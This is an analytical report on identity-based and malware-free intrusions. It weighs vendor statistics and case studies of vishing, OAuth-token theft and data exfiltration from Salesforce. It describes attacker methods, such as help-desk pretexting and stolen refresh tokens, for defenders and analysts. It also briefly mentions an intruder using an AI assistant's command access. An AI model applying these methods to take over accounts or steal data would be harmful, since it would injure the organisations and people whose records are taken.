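# Identity-based and malware-free intrusions: whether attackers log in because software defenses have hardened

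## What counts as an identity-based or malware-free attack?

In an identity-based attack, an intruder uses a real account to get into an organization's computer systems. The intruder presents a password, key or token that the system accepts, and gets the same access as the account's owner. A malware-free attack is malicious activity that does not rely on malicious software. Security companies tend to mention the two together to support the claim that intruders have stopped breaking in through software flaws and now log in instead. They often offer an explanation too. The *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) from CrowdStrike, which sells security software, ties intruders' growing abuse of trusted accounts, suppliers and programs to increasingly sophisticated defenses.

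The claim and the explanation are separate statements, and it is hard to test either without knowing what people are counting.

### The stages of an intrusion

Initial access is the step by which an intruder first gets into an organization's systems. The intruder then usually looks for accounts with more privileges and moves from the first machine to others. Once they have the access they need, criminals copy data and threaten to publish it, or encrypt the victim's files with ransomware and demand money for the key. Spies mostly copy data and try to keep their access. Some intruders don't need to spread, because a person who logs straight into an online customer database has already reached the data.

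An exploit is code or input that uses a flaw in software to gain access or control. The flaw is a zero-day if attacks begin before the software's maker has a fix. Malware is malicious software that runs on the victim's machines, for example to keep a way back in or to encrypt files. An intruder can use either an exploit or malware without the other.

A standard defense is endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on laptops and servers that records activity and flags or blocks malicious behavior. EDR usually cannot run on edge devices, which are the firewalls, routers and VPN gateways between an internal network and the internet. (A VPN is an encrypted connection that staff use to reach the office network from outside.) Google Cloud lists targeting edge devices as one way the more capable groups avoid detection.

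A valid credential is a real password, key or token that the system accepts, no matter who uses it. Multifactor authentication (MFA) requires something besides the password, such as a code, an approval on a phone or a hardware key. Microsoft, while promoting its own login products, wrote that a second step can cut the risk of compromise by 99.9%, but conceded that attackers were starting to get around it. One way they can do so is by stealing a session token, which the system issues after a login as proof that it happened, so that a website need not ask for the password on every page. Anyone who copies the token can take over the session without entering a password or completing MFA. An OAuth token similarly lets an application act for a user without her password, for example to export her customer records.

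Intruders collect credentials in several ways. An infostealer is malware that copies saved passwords and session tokens from a device, often for sale. Phishing is a message that tries to make the reader do something, such as enter a password on a fake page or open an attachment. Pretexting deceives a person with an invented scenario, usually in live conversation, and voice phishing is deception by telephone. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* separates phishing from pretexting by whether someone on the other end is responding, and argues that the two need different defenses. For example, checking where an email came from does not help a help-desk worker vet a caller.

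Once inside, an intruder needs to control computers remotely. Intruders use the same commercial remote management tools as administrators, which the victim's security software may already allow. The security industry calls this "living off the land", and the press was explaining the phrase by September 2015, in articles such as CIO's *Attackers go on malware-free diet* (2015).

### Getting in, and what comes after

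The slogan about logging in describes how attackers first gain access. The malware-free label mostly describes what they do afterward, though CrowdStrike's wording has varied, and an older definition reported by CPO Magazine depended on whether the initial tactic wrote a file to disk. An intrusion can begin with a login or not, and can use malware afterward or not, which gives four kinds. Several of the examples below come from *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report of Mandiant, a Google-owned incident-response firm that gives groups of intruders code names such as UNC6040.

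| How the intruder got in | Malware afterward | Ordinary tools afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | Mandiant investigated intruders who used a flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite, a package for running a company's finances and operations, and then deployed a malicious Java program, GOLDVEIN.JAVA. | An intruder exploits an unpatched application that faces the internet, then runs the victim's machines with commercial remote management software. This is a composite of methods that Verizon describes. |
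| Login | Callers from the group that the press calls Scattered Spider posed as employees and asked help desks to reset passwords and MFA settings, according to Mandiant. CrowdStrike lists the group among ransomware crews. | UNC6040 telephoned employees and talked them into giving up credentials and authorizing a doctored version of a legitimate cloud application. Mandiant traced the data theft, and the later extortion notes, to those calls. |

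Verizon describes intruders who combine exploits, stolen credentials and remote management software, but most of the breaches in that group (77%) involve ransomware, which is malware. An intruder can use ordinary tools for days and then deploy ransomware in the last hour, so whether the intrusion counts as malware-free depends on when the observer stops watching.

Two of the table's cells complicate the slogan that intruders log in. A gang that logs in with a stolen password and then encrypts everything has carried out an identity-based attack that uses malware. A spy who exploits a firewall and then uses only the commands that come with Windows has stayed malware-free, and may not have used anyone's password to get in. CrowdStrike's report that 82% of its detections in 2025 were malware-free is therefore compatible with more logins, more exploits, or both. The figure describes the table's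 columns (whether the attacker used malware), but the slogan is about its rows (how the attacker got in).

### Cases that fit badly

Suppose an infostealer on an employee's home computer copies her password, and a month later someone uses the password to enter her employer's VPN. The intrusion depended on malware, but the malware ran on a machine that the employer may never see. Mandiant classifies such a case under stolen credentials, a category it typically uses when the first evidence of malicious activity is the intruder logging on. That seems to describe the entry accurately. The intrusion may also appear malware-free in the employer's EDR data, but it doesn't show that criminals have given up on malware.

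It is harder to tell how often ransomware begins this way. Verizon matched ransomware victims against records of leaked credentials and found a leak within the year for 73% of them. For half of that group, a leak had occurred in the 95 days before the victim's name became public. But small organizations in the data had a median of seven leaks a year, or about one every 52 days, and larger ones had around twenty. Leaks are so frequent that chance alone would put one shortly before most attacks. Malware is also not the largest source of stolen passwords. Li, Ranieri and colleagues (2017), in *Data breaches, phishing, or malware?*, measured the underground trade for a year and identified 788,000 potential victims of keyloggers (malware that records typing), 12.4 million potential victims of phishing kits, and 1.9 billion usernames and passwords from data breaches.

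A phishing email can install malware without an exploit or a login if the reader opens the attachment and runs the program herself. ClickFix, a trick that spread widely in 2025, also relies on the victim's actions. A visitor to a fake CAPTCHA page is persuaded to paste a command into her own computer, and the command downloads the malware. The table needs a third row for persuasion, which Verizon and Mandiant both put in separate categories. A fall in the share of exploits therefore need not mean a rise in logins. If the reader instead gives up her password in reply to a phishing email and the intruder uses it, the attack is identity-based, although a report that classifies attacks by their first step may still list it as phishing.

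An employee who copies customer files using her own account has valid credentials and needs no malware. On a literal reading she is an identity-based, malware-free attacker, but she is hardly what people have in mind when they say that attackers log in. Verizon classes her conduct as misuse, meaning the use of entrusted privileges against their purpose. It leaves misuse out of its chart of entry routes, which is reasonable because she already had access. Mandiant keeps insiders in its chart as a separate category. Most of those it found in 2025 were North Korean IT workers, who had genuine accounts but were arguably not genuine employees. Mandiant also found criminals bribing staff for passwords. If an outsider logs in with a password bought this way, that is an identity-based attack in the ordinary sense.

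Access brokers, criminals who obtain entry to organizations and sell it to others, are the hardest case to classify. Verizon found offers of around $700 for an ordinary account and $1,300 for an administrator's. VPN access made up 44% of the offers whose connection type was known. A buyer of VPN access logs in, but the broker may have first got in by exploiting a software flaw. Some offers relied on ProxyShell and ProxyLogon, flaws in Microsoft's Exchange mail server, mostly two to three years after their disclosure. If initial access means the first step by anyone, those intrusions began with an unpatched server, whatever the buyer did later.

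Mandiant uses the category "prior compromise" when an attacker enters through a foothold that a separate group established. The category doesn't specify how the earlier group got in. Mandiant's stolen-credentials category also includes passwords from criminal forums, so how Mandiant classifies purchased access probably depends on whether the broker sold a working foothold or only a password.

### What the figures count

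Verizon pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurance brokers, and converts them to a common vocabulary. It defines an incident as any event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information asset, and a breach as an incident with confirmed disclosure of data to someone unauthorized. The 2026 edition covers more than 31,000 incidents between November 2024 and October 2025, of which more than 22,000 were breaches. The proportion was much lower for lost or stolen devices and documents, where Verizon could count only 88 of 525 incidents as breaches, perhaps because many victims could not tell whether anyone had read the data.

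Verizon counts the use of a stolen password as "hacking", so a high figure for hacking doesn't show whether intruders exploited software or logged in. One breach can also involve several actions. Hacking appeared in 64% of breaches and malware in 63%, so at least 27% involved both. Verizon does not present its sample as representative of all breaches, and it warns that ransomware may be overrepresented because so many samples are available.

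Mandiant's figures come from its own investigations, which totaled more than 500,000 hours of work in 2025. It calculates the share for each entry route from only the investigations in which it could identify a route. Its clients chose to call in outside investigators, and they are probably larger than the average victim and face more serious intrusions.

CrowdStrike's 82% is a share of detections, which are instances of malicious activity it spots among its customers. One intrusion can set off many detections, and so can a failed attack. In 2025 a group that CrowdStrike calls Chatty Spider persuaded an employee of an American law firm to grant access through Quick Assist, Microsoft's remote-help tool, and within four minutes was trying to send files out. CrowdStrike's staff spotted the activity before the copying was complete. This case counts as a detection, but if no data got out, it is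 not a breach by Verizon's definition, and it would enter Mandiant's figures only if the law firm had hired Mandiant.

Whether an attack counts as malware-free can depend on whether the unit is the intrusion or the machine. In a case from the edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends* that covers 2011, intruders at a technology company compromised 63 systems, and investigators found malware on 12 of them. The intrusion as a whole therefore involved malware, but investigators found none on 81% of the compromised machines. That percentage slightly overstates the malware-free share, because on a dozen of the remaining 51 machines the main evidence was a remnant of earlier malware. Across all its cases that year, Mandiant found malware on 54% of compromised machines and found that intruders used valid credentials in 100% of cases.

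### Where the slogan came from

The 100% figure suggests that attackers' use of real accounts is not new. But it covers use at any stage of an attack, and Mandiant said at the time that advanced attackers often got their first foothold with malware and switched to real accounts afterward.

By September 2015, people were making the stronger claim, about how attackers get in. Lemos (2015), in *Hackers Using Victim's Own Software to Breach Network, Firm Says*, reported that in nearly every intrusion Dell SecureWorks had investigated over the past year, the attackers got in with compromised credentials and moved around with administrators' tools. In January 2016 Rob Joyce, who ran the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency, told a conference that hackers used zero-days less often than people thought. That May the security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Credential Stealing as an Attack Vector*,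 quoted Joyce and called stolen credentials the most common way into networks. One of his examples was the break-in at Hacking Team, a maker of surveillance software, but a commenter quoted the hacker's own account of spending two weeks developing a zero-day exploit for an embedded device. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, NCSC (2017), described attackers moving away from malware and toward VPN and remote desktop connections with stolen credentials.

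Centrify (2018), a company that sold controls on administrators' accounts, used the catchphrase in a press release of 5 December 2018, writing that attackers were "no longer hacking their way in; they are logging in". The best-known version is in Microsoft's *The passwordless future is here* (2021), a post of 15 September in which Vasu Jakkal, a vice president, quoted her colleague Bret Arsenault: "Hackers don't break in, they log in." The post announced that customers could now delete their passwords and sign in with Microsoft's login app or other methods. Fortune (2021) repeated Arsenault's line five days later.

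By August 2024 it was a headline for SGNL, another vendor of identity products. In *Hackers Don't Break In*, SGNL co-founder Gustavson (2024) called credential attacks the new norm and cited a Verizon finding that stolen credentials had appeared in 31% of breaches over the previous ten years. More than two-thirds of breaches therefore had no stolen credential on record, and a single figure for the whole decade cannot show whether the share changed during it.

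## How can an intruder steal data without an exploit or malware?

An intruder can steal data without an exploit or malware by using an account that already has permission to read it. The theft then looks much like normal employee activity to the company's systems. The intruder needs a credential or token, a login system that accepts it, a way to find the valuable data and a way to copy it out. Ordinary business software can provide everything except the credential or token.

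### The stages of a login-based theft

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) described the first stage in an alert about criminals who have been stealing data from cloud services since mid-2025. Callers pose as a company's IT staff or as one of its suppliers, and tell an employee that her account or MFA settings need an urgent change. They send her to a fake login page whose address contains the company's name. In the more elaborate version, the page relays her password and one-time code to the real login system, and the intruder keeps the session token that the system issues. The code expires quickly, but the intruder uses it at once. Callers also pose as employees and sometimes persuade help desk staff to register the intruder's device for MFA.

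The login system accepts all this because it cannot identify the person typing. It can check that the password is right, that someone completed the second step and, if the company has set it up, which device and network address the request came from. After login, a copy of the session token is often enough to get in. Applications often also hold a refresh token, which lets them obtain new session tokens without anyone logging in again. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that sessions created from a stolen refresh token bypass MFA and look like the application's normal activity. *The Salesloft incident* (2025), by Okta, a company that sells login systems, describes a remedy called DPoP, which works only where developers have built it in. It ties a token to the program that requested it, so a copy fails on any other machine.

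With single sign-on (SSO), one stolen login can open many applications. An employee logs in once to an identity provider, such as Okta or Microsoft's Entra ID, which confirms her identity to the company's other applications. An intruder in her session can open whatever she can, which may include email, document stores, customer databases and personnel systems. Decipher's *Google Mandiant* (2026) reported that intruders using the name ShinyHunters were stealing SSO credentials together with MFA codes, and were stealing from more kinds of cloud service than before. But SSO also gives defenders one place to require MFA, keep records and shut off a stolen account. Mandiant recommends routing every cloud application through a central identity provider.

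Besides remote management tools, intruders can use other legitimate features in place of malware. They can find valuable files with a document system's search box. Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026) advises companies to look out for searches for words such as "confidential" and "vpn". Intruders can also register a device for MFA, which gives them a way back in without installing a back door. Some then delete the automatic email telling the employee about the new device.

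Intruders can use AI assistants for the same purpose if the assistants have permission to run commands. *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes cases from the security company Elastic. In one, an intruder who already had access to a Mac ran commands through the ChatGPT desktop application to read an internal document about company infrastructure and then open the user's store of saved passwords. The case did not involve a known flaw in the application.

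An intruder can take data out through services that the company already uses. They can copy customer records with the database's own export function, or upload files from a laptop to a personal account on Google Drive or Microsoft OneDrive. A company that relies on these services can't easily block them, and a firewall may not distinguish an upload to a stranger's account from an upload to a colleague's.

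### CHATTY SPIDER: remote help for a law firm

CHATTY SPIDER usually telephones employees and persuades them to install remote management software. For the law firm where an employee let the group in through Quick Assist, CrowdStrike published a timeline, counted from the moment of access:

| Time after access | What the intruder did |
|---|---|
| 2 min 24 s | Downloaded WinSCP, a legitimate program for transferring files |
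| 2 min 44 s | Ran WinSCP, but a firewall blocked the connection |
| 2 min 54 s | Opened Google Drive |
| 3 min 16 s | Began going through files and folders on the workstation |
| 4 min 3 s | Began moving data to Google Drive |

Two defenses acted against the intruder. The firewall blocked a file-transfer program from connecting to an outside server, but it evidently didn't block Google Drive, so the intruder lost only a few seconds. The second defense was OverWatch, CrowdStrike's team of analysts who search customers' security records for suspicious activity. They could see what happened because CrowdStrike was monitoring the workstation. None of the programs was malicious, but a remote-help session followed by a new transfer tool, a blocked connection and a switch to Google Drive is unusual on a lawyer's computer. CrowdStrike does not specify which of these events its analysts noticed first.

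Some data may already have left by the time analysts detect a theft in progress. The timeline shows the Google Drive activity continuing until almost 86 minutes after the first access, and CrowdStrike doesn't say how much the intruder copied. CrowdStrike also chose the case for a report that promotes OverWatch, and it could hardly have included one that its analysts never noticed. The case therefore shows that detection is possible, but not how often it succeeds.

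The FBI's *Silent Ransom Group Targeting Law Firms* (2025), which covers the same group under another name, warned that the group's attacks leave few traces on a computer and that conventional antivirus products are unlikely to flag them, because the tools are legitimate. The group also has little need for administrator rights, because a portable version of WinSCP runs without them. Callers sometimes told the employee that the IT work would have to continue overnight, which presumably gave them time alone with the machine.

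*Seeking Counsel* (Reams, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) attributes to the group a campaign against dozens of American legal, financial and professional firms between January and May 2026. According to the FBI's *Silent Ransom Group Impersonating IT Personnel through Social Engineering* (2026), by that spring the group was sending people to the offices of employees who refused to grant remote access. The visitor claims to need a backup of the computer and plugs in a storage device, so the data leaves the building without crossing the firewall.

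### UNC6040: an application that the employee approved

UNC6040's callers were after companies' data in Salesforce, a cloud service where businesses keep customer records. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) found that the intruders manipulated people in every observed case and never exploited a flaw in Salesforce.

Salesforce lets customers connect outside applications to their data, and one of its own applications, Data Loader, moves records in bulk. The caller, posing as IT support, guided the employee to Salesforce's real page for connecting an application and had her enter a code. The code linked her company's data to a copy of Data Loader that the intruder controlled. Some copies were named "My Ticket Portal" to match the caller's story about a support ticket. The intruder then used the application to query and download the company's records. Some versions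 of Data Loader were doctored, but the intruder ran the program outside the company, so the victim's machines contained no malicious software.

Salesforce requires MFA for direct logins, and MFA correctly confirmed the employee's identity, but it could not check whether the application she was approving belonged to her IT department. Limiting who may connect an application would have helped, but that limit was missing or too loose wherever an ordinary employee could complete the step. Sometimes the callers also asked for passwords and MFA codes, and used them to add the application themselves.

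The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) explained that once an application is authorized, it gets around MFA, password resets and login monitoring. An employee who became suspicious and changed her password would not necessarily have cut the intruder off. Because Salesforce issues the application's OAuth token, the intruder's activity can look like that of a trusted integration.

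Some victims noticed the theft in time to limit it. In one case, the intruder exported the data in small portions and had retrieved only about 10% of it when the victim detected the activity and revoked access. Another intruder began with small test queries, then rapidly increased the volume and was soon extracting whole tables. Google Threat Intelligence Group does not explain how the first victim detected the activity, so it's hard to know whether the second victim lacked the same control or ignored it.

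In June 2025, the same month Google published its warning, an intruder used similar methods to reach one of Google's own Salesforce databases, which held contact details and notes about small and medium-sized businesses. The intruder retrieved some of the data before losing access, and Google described the stolen data as basic and largely public. Google knew the attack unusually well and still fell for it, although it seems to have limited the damage.

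In some intrusions, UNC6040 stole Salesforce records and then used employees' credentials to get into their Okta and Microsoft 365 accounts and take data there too. Some victims received no extortion demand until months after the theft.

### Salesloft Drift: tokens stolen from a supplier

In the Salesloft Drift compromise, the intruder stole companies' data without having to deceive anyone who worked there. Drift is a chatbot, owned by the sales-software company Salesloft, that businesses put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many businesses had connected it to Salesforce, and Salesloft held the OAuth tokens for those connections. The stolen tokens let the intruder enter many companies' Salesforce databases as Drift. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

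The trade publication CyberScoop reported that, according to Salesloft, the intruder first got into the company's account on GitHub, a service for storing software code, and then entered Drift's systems in Amazon's cloud and took the tokens. At the time of that report, Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account. The thefts from Salesloft's customers required neither an exploit nor malware, but the break-in at Salesloft that made them possible may have required one or both.

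The internet-infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) published an unusually detailed account of a data theft from its Salesforce database. The intruder first logged in on the evening of August 12, 2025, and listed the kinds of record the database held. Over the next two days they examined the structure of the customer-support cases, counted users and accounts, and looked up how much data Salesforce would let an application request. After nearly 48 hours they returned to count the cases. On August 17 they logged in from a different network address and exported the text of the cases in three minutes and 22 seconds. They deleted the export job 24 seconds later, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs.

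Salesforce accepted the token because it was valid, and MFA did not apply because no person was logging in. The logs recorded each visit and query, but nobody at Cloudflare acted on them. The intruder's first network address belonged to Amazon's cloud, where Drift also ran, so it may not have looked unusual. A bulk export of support cases from a second address, at another hosting company, was a better clue. Salesloft revoked the tokens on August 20, and Cloudflare learned that it was a victim on August 23, six days after the export.

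Support cases can be valuable to an intruder because customers paste passwords and keys into them when asking for help. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text, replaced them all, and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) judged in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the campaign's main purpose was to steal credentials. The intruder searched the stolen data for passwords and for access keys to other cloud services, which could provide the logins for another theft.

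Okta was a target too, but its data stayed safe because it had configured Salesforce to accept connections only from approved network addresses. When the intruder tried a stolen Drift token from an unapproved address, Salesforce refused it. Okta's security chief described a "short burst of attempts" to CyberScoop. CyberScoop also reported that many companies don't set such address limits because doing so is laborious and requires help from every supplier involved. Okta complained that many cloud services don't offer the option. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that intruders repeated the method from late October 2025, using tokens from another supplier, Gainsight, and that Okta's controls protected it again.

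Okta has an obvious interest in telling this story, but it matters for the claim that intruders log in because technical defenses have become too good, since a technical defense also stopped this login. Much of the difference in outcome between Cloudflare and Okta came from a setting, as both companies used Drift and Salesforce and the intruder had a stolen token for each.

### What EDR can and cannot see

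EDR can record which programs start on a computer, which files they open and which servers they contact. These activities made up most of the intrusion in the law firm case.

Cloudflare's case was different because the intruder copied the data from Salesforce's servers to their own computer. Cloudflare couldn't install EDR on either, and the data never passed through a Cloudflare laptop or the company's network. EDR working perfectly on every Cloudflare machine could still have missed the theft. Cloudflare later reviewed its endpoint records as part of checking whether the intruder had gone beyond the support cases.

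UNC6040's attacks may have left some evidence in the victim company's own records. An employee's computer may have recorded a visit to Salesforce's website and the entry of a code, which is unremarkable for someone who uses Salesforce every day. If she visited a fake login page on that computer, the company's web-filtering records might contain the suspicious address. But the callers also had victims open such pages on their mobile phones, which a company may not monitor. The data then went directly from Salesforce to the intruder's application, without passing through the employee's computer.

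For attacks that start with a phone call and a change to someone's MFA settings, Mandiant advises checking the identity provider's logs first, because the earliest reliable signs appear there rather than on a workstation. A company that has invested only in EDR has good records of activity on its devices but not of these early signs. EDR still helps against stolen logins, because many intruders log in and then try to control laptops and servers, where it can detect them.

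### The traces that logins leave

A login-based theft still leaves traces, some of them distinctive. The table draws on warning signs that Mandiant and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published in 2026, and includes some innocent explanations that an analyst would have to rule out.

| Trace | Where to find it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A new device or method for MFA | Identity provider's logs | The employee has a new phone |
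| A session from an unusual country, or two sessions in distant places within minutes | Identity provider's logs | Travel, or a VPN |
| A newly connected application, especially just after an unexpected call from "IT" | Cloud service's audit log | A real IT project |
| An integration connecting from a network its supplier doesn't use | Cloud service's login and activity logs | The supplier has moved its servers |
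| A sudden bulk download | Cloud service's export or file-access logs | A backup or a data migration |
| A deleted security-notification email | Email audit log | An employee tidying her inbox |

Combinations of events are better signs of an intrusion than single events. Mandiant suggests an alert when someone logs in from a new country using an MFA method that is also new for that person, and another when the MFA settings of three or more people are changed from one network address within ten minutes. Employees change MFA settings far less often than they log in, so analysts would have fewer false alarms. Bulk downloads are harder to detect. One of Mandiant's draft rules is triggered when a single session opens at least 50 documents of three or more types within five minutes, and Mandiant expects companies to test and adjust such rules before relying on them.

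The traces help only if the company keeps the records and a person or program examines them. Most of the Salesforce logs that matter for security require a paid add-on. Basic login histories don't show the large downloads that Mandiant observed, and companies without better records often learn of a theft only when they receive an extortion note. Separate alerts can also fail to show the full extent of an intrusion. Elastic Security Labs' research series, *Threat Command*, lists an investigation of an AI-run intrusion that used eight identities in four Amazon cloud accounts over 16 days. Six detection rules each caught only part of it.

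### How much time defenders have

Pogorelec reported in November 2026 that Elastic had found intruders logging in with stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after infection. The average comes from 27 confirmed infostealer cases on customers' computers, so every case involved malware. Criminals who buy a password weeks after its theft would probably not appear in such a sample, so the average is a poor estimate of how long stolen passwords generally go unused.

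CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the interval between a criminal's first access and the first move to another machine. The average fell from 98 minutes in 2021 to 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. This measure doesn't capture thefts like the one at the law firm, because CHATTY SPIDER takes what it can reach from the first computer and doesn't try to spread. Its intrusions often lasted less than an hour. TechNadu's *UNC3753 Targeted US Law Firms in Vishing Extortion Campaign* reported that many cases in the same group's early 2026 campaign went from first contact to theft and extortion within one business day.

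An analyst who reviews alerts the next morning is too late to stop any of these exports. But defenders sometimes have much longer to detect the intruder before a fast export begins. Cloudflare's intruder took the data in less than four minutes, but had first logged in four and a half days earlier.

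## Do intruders now enter by login more often than by software flaw?

Intruders enter by software flaw more often than by login, if only stolen credentials count as logins. In the latest figures from both Verizon and Mandiant, exploits are the most common first step, at just under a third of cases, and stolen credentials are well behind. The gap mostly closes if we also count cases in which intruders tricked someone into letting them in. Exploits are rare in break-ins to cloud services.

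### The latest figures

In Verizon's 2026 report, 31% of breaches that didn't involve employee error or misuse began with the exploitation of a software flaw, up from 20% in the previous edition. Credential abuse, mainly the use of stolen credentials, fell from 22% to 13% and is no longer the most common starting point. Mandiant's share for stolen credentials also fell, from 16% in 2024 to 9% in 2025.

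| First step | Verizon, 2026 edition | Mandiant, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 31% | 32% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Phishing (Mandiant: email only) | 16% | 6% |
| Live deception (pretexting or voice phishing) | 6% | 11% |
| Foothold left by another group | not listed | 10% |
| Malicious or hacked website | not listed | 8% |
| Insider | left out | 6% |
| Compromise of a third party | not listed | 5% |
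| Everything else | 34% | 13% |

The two figures for exploits are almost the same even though the companies collect cases very differently, which is somewhat reassuring. But the samples aren't independent, because both cover a year in which several groups attacked the same few products at many organizations. The companies also define exploits differently. Mandiant counts an exploit only if the flaw has a CVE identifier, a number in a public catalog of software flaws. It puts SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a website's input, under "everything else".

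Part of the nine-point fall in Verizon's credential figure comes from a change in categories. In 2026 Verizon added pretexting to its list of intruders' first steps. Suppose a caller persuades a help desk to reset an employee's password and then logs in as her. That case could previously count as credential abuse, because the list had no place for the call, but it now counts as pretexting. Without the new category, credential abuse would have been 16%, three points higher than reported. The other six points of the fall need another explanation.

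Pretexting itself was as common as the year before, within statistical error. Verizon added it because a significant number of high-profile ransomware breaches had begun that way.

Mandiant also revised its categories for 2025 to separate live conversation from email. The change may have moved some cases out of the stolen credentials category too, but Mandiant does not publish a figure using the old categories, so it's hard to know how much of the seven-point fall in stolen credentials is real.

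### Logins after the first step

An intruder who starts with an exploit often also uses someone's account. Verizon found credential abuse at some point in 39% of breaches, three times the share in which it was the first step. So in about a quarter of breaches, the intruder got in some other way and used credentials later.

Exploits, by contrast, appear somewhere in 32% of the breaches in Verizon's data and are the first step in 31%, so intruders seem to use them almost entirely to get in. The one-point gap is not exact, because Verizon calculates the two figures from slightly different sets of breaches.

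This explains some of the disagreement about whether attackers log in. Intruders use credentials at some point in 39% of breaches and exploits in 32%, but they first get in through exploits in 31% and through credentials in 13%. Stolen credentials and exploits each appear in 39% of the more elaborate break-ins that Verizon calls "system intrusion", most of which involve ransomware.

Attackers sometimes exploit a software flaw to obtain a login. In 2025 they used a flaw nicknamed CitrixBleed 2 to steal session tokens from NetScaler devices, which many companies put in front of their internal applications. Verizon lists critical infrastructure in the Netherlands among the victims. Such an attack begins with an exploit, even if the intruder then gets in with a stolen token. Fixing the flaw in time would have prevented the theft, but a stronger password would not have.

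### Adding up deception and accounts

Counting only stolen credentials is too narrow a way to measure how often intruders log in, because a phishing email or phone call is often a way to get a password. A broader measure also includes phishing and live deception, such as phone calls.

| | Exploits | Stolen credentials | Stolen credentials, phishing and live deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, 2026 edition | 31% | 13% | 35% |
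| Mandiant, all 2025 cases | 32% | 9% | 26% |
| Mandiant, 2025 cloud cases | 6% | 16% | 54% |

On this measure the two datasets disagree. Deception and accounts lead by four points in Verizon's data and trail by six in Mandiant's.

The lead in Verizon's data used to be much larger. In Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025), credential abuse and phishing together came to about 37%, against 20% for exploitation, and Verizon commented that "non-vulnerability vectors are still the norm". That remains true if everything other than an exploit counts as a non-vulnerability route, but a lead of 17 points for credentials and phishing has become a lead of one. (Under the old categories, the 2026 figures would be about 32% and 31%.)

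The sum is a rough measure, partly because it counts some cases that involved no login, such as phishing emails that install malware and calls that end in a remote-control session.

The sum also leaves out some logins. The intruders who stole Drift's tokens used valid credentials against hundreds of companies, but those companies could fall under third-party compromise. Mandiant puts password guessing (brute force) under "everything else". One could reasonably add Mandiant's insiders (6%) and third-party compromises (5%) to the 26%, which gives 37%, more than the share for exploits. One could also leave out the insiders, because most were North Korean IT workers whom the victims had hired. The shares for logins and exploits are close enough that these choices determine which is larger.

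The 10% of Mandiant's cases that began with another group's foothold could count as either logins or software flaws. Among ransomware cases, the earlier group had most often got in through a malicious or hacked website. Those cases probably count as neither, because the victim was usually tricked into running malware.

Which measure to use depends on the question. The exploit figure shows how many breaches perfect patching could have prevented at the first step, the broader sum shows how many began with a person or an account, and the 39% figure shows how often better control of accounts might have interrupted a breach at any stage.

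### Where logins lead

Intruders enter cloud services by login more often than by software flaw on almost any measure. In Mandiant's cloud cases, voice phishing was the most common route at 23%, followed by third-party compromise (17%), stolen credentials (16%), email phishing (15%) and insiders (14%). Exploits were the least common of the named routes at 6%, less than half the share of stolen credentials alone.

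A likely reason is that customers of an online service don't run its software. The provider maintains the servers and fixes flaws for all customers at once. The customer decides who has an account, what each account may read and which outside applications may connect, and intruders abused these permissions in the Salesforce thefts. A company that moves its data from its own servers to such a service gives intruders fewer chances to exploit a flaw and more reason to target its accounts, even if neither the company's defenses nor the provider's have improved.

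The ranking also partly reflects the activity of a few groups. Mandiant attributes significant data-theft campaigns in 2025 to the Scattered Spider callers and to the extortionists who followed up UNC6040's thefts. If police arrested the members of two such groups, voice phishing might drop several places in the next edition.

Cloud cases cannot have been much more than 30% of Mandiant's total, because third-party compromise began 17% of them but only 5% of all cases. This assumes that Mandiant applied the same categories to both. If the share was 30%, exploits began about 43% of the non-cloud cases. The overall figure of 32% for exploits may therefore be an average of two quite different situations, and a poor guide for a company whose systems are almost entirely in the cloud or almost entirely outside it.

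Ransomware cases are more mixed. Mandiant found that 30% began with another group's foothold (double the 2024 share), 27% with an exploit, 20% with brute force and 10% with stolen credentials. Guessed and stolen passwords both let an intruder log in, so logins accounted for about 30%, slightly more than exploits. But ransomware made up only 13% of Mandiant's investigations, so these percentages rest on far fewer cases than the overall figures, and a three-point difference means little.

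Industries differ as well. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) gives three routes for each of these four:

| Industry | Exploits | Phishing | Credential abuse | Phishing and credential abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 38% | 13% | 11% | 24% |
| Education | 34% | 22% | 8% | 30% |
| Finance and insurance | 22% | 20% | 15% | 35% |
| Healthcare | 20% | 14% | 11% | 25% |

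Exploits are the largest single route in all four industries. But phishing and credential abuse together exceed exploits by 13 points in finance and fall short of them by 14 in manufacturing. Verizon warns that reporting rules differ by industry and that some samples are small, so these differences may partly reflect who has to report a breach. Even so, a bank has little reason to plan around the average for all industries.

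### The figures since 2020

In Verizon's data, the share of intrusions that start with stolen credentials has fallen a long way, and Mandiant has found exploits to be the most common first step for six years in a row. If intruders had been steadily switching from exploits to logins, the share starting with stolen credentials should have grown.

In the table, each Verizon figure covers the 12 months that end in October of the year shown.

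| Year | Verizon: stolen credentials | Verizon: phishing | Verizon: exploits | Mandiant: stolen credentials | Mandiant: email phishing | Mandiant: exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | – | – | – | – | Most common |
| 2021 | About 50% | 15–19% | 5–8% | – | – | Most common |
| 2022 | 49% | 12% | 5% | – | 22% | Most common |
| 2023 | 38%, later revised to 31% | About 15% | About 15% | – | 17% | Most common |
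| 2024 | 22% | 15–16% | 20% | 16% | 14% | Most common |
| 2025 | 13% (16% on the old list) | 16% | 31% | 9% | 6% | 32% |

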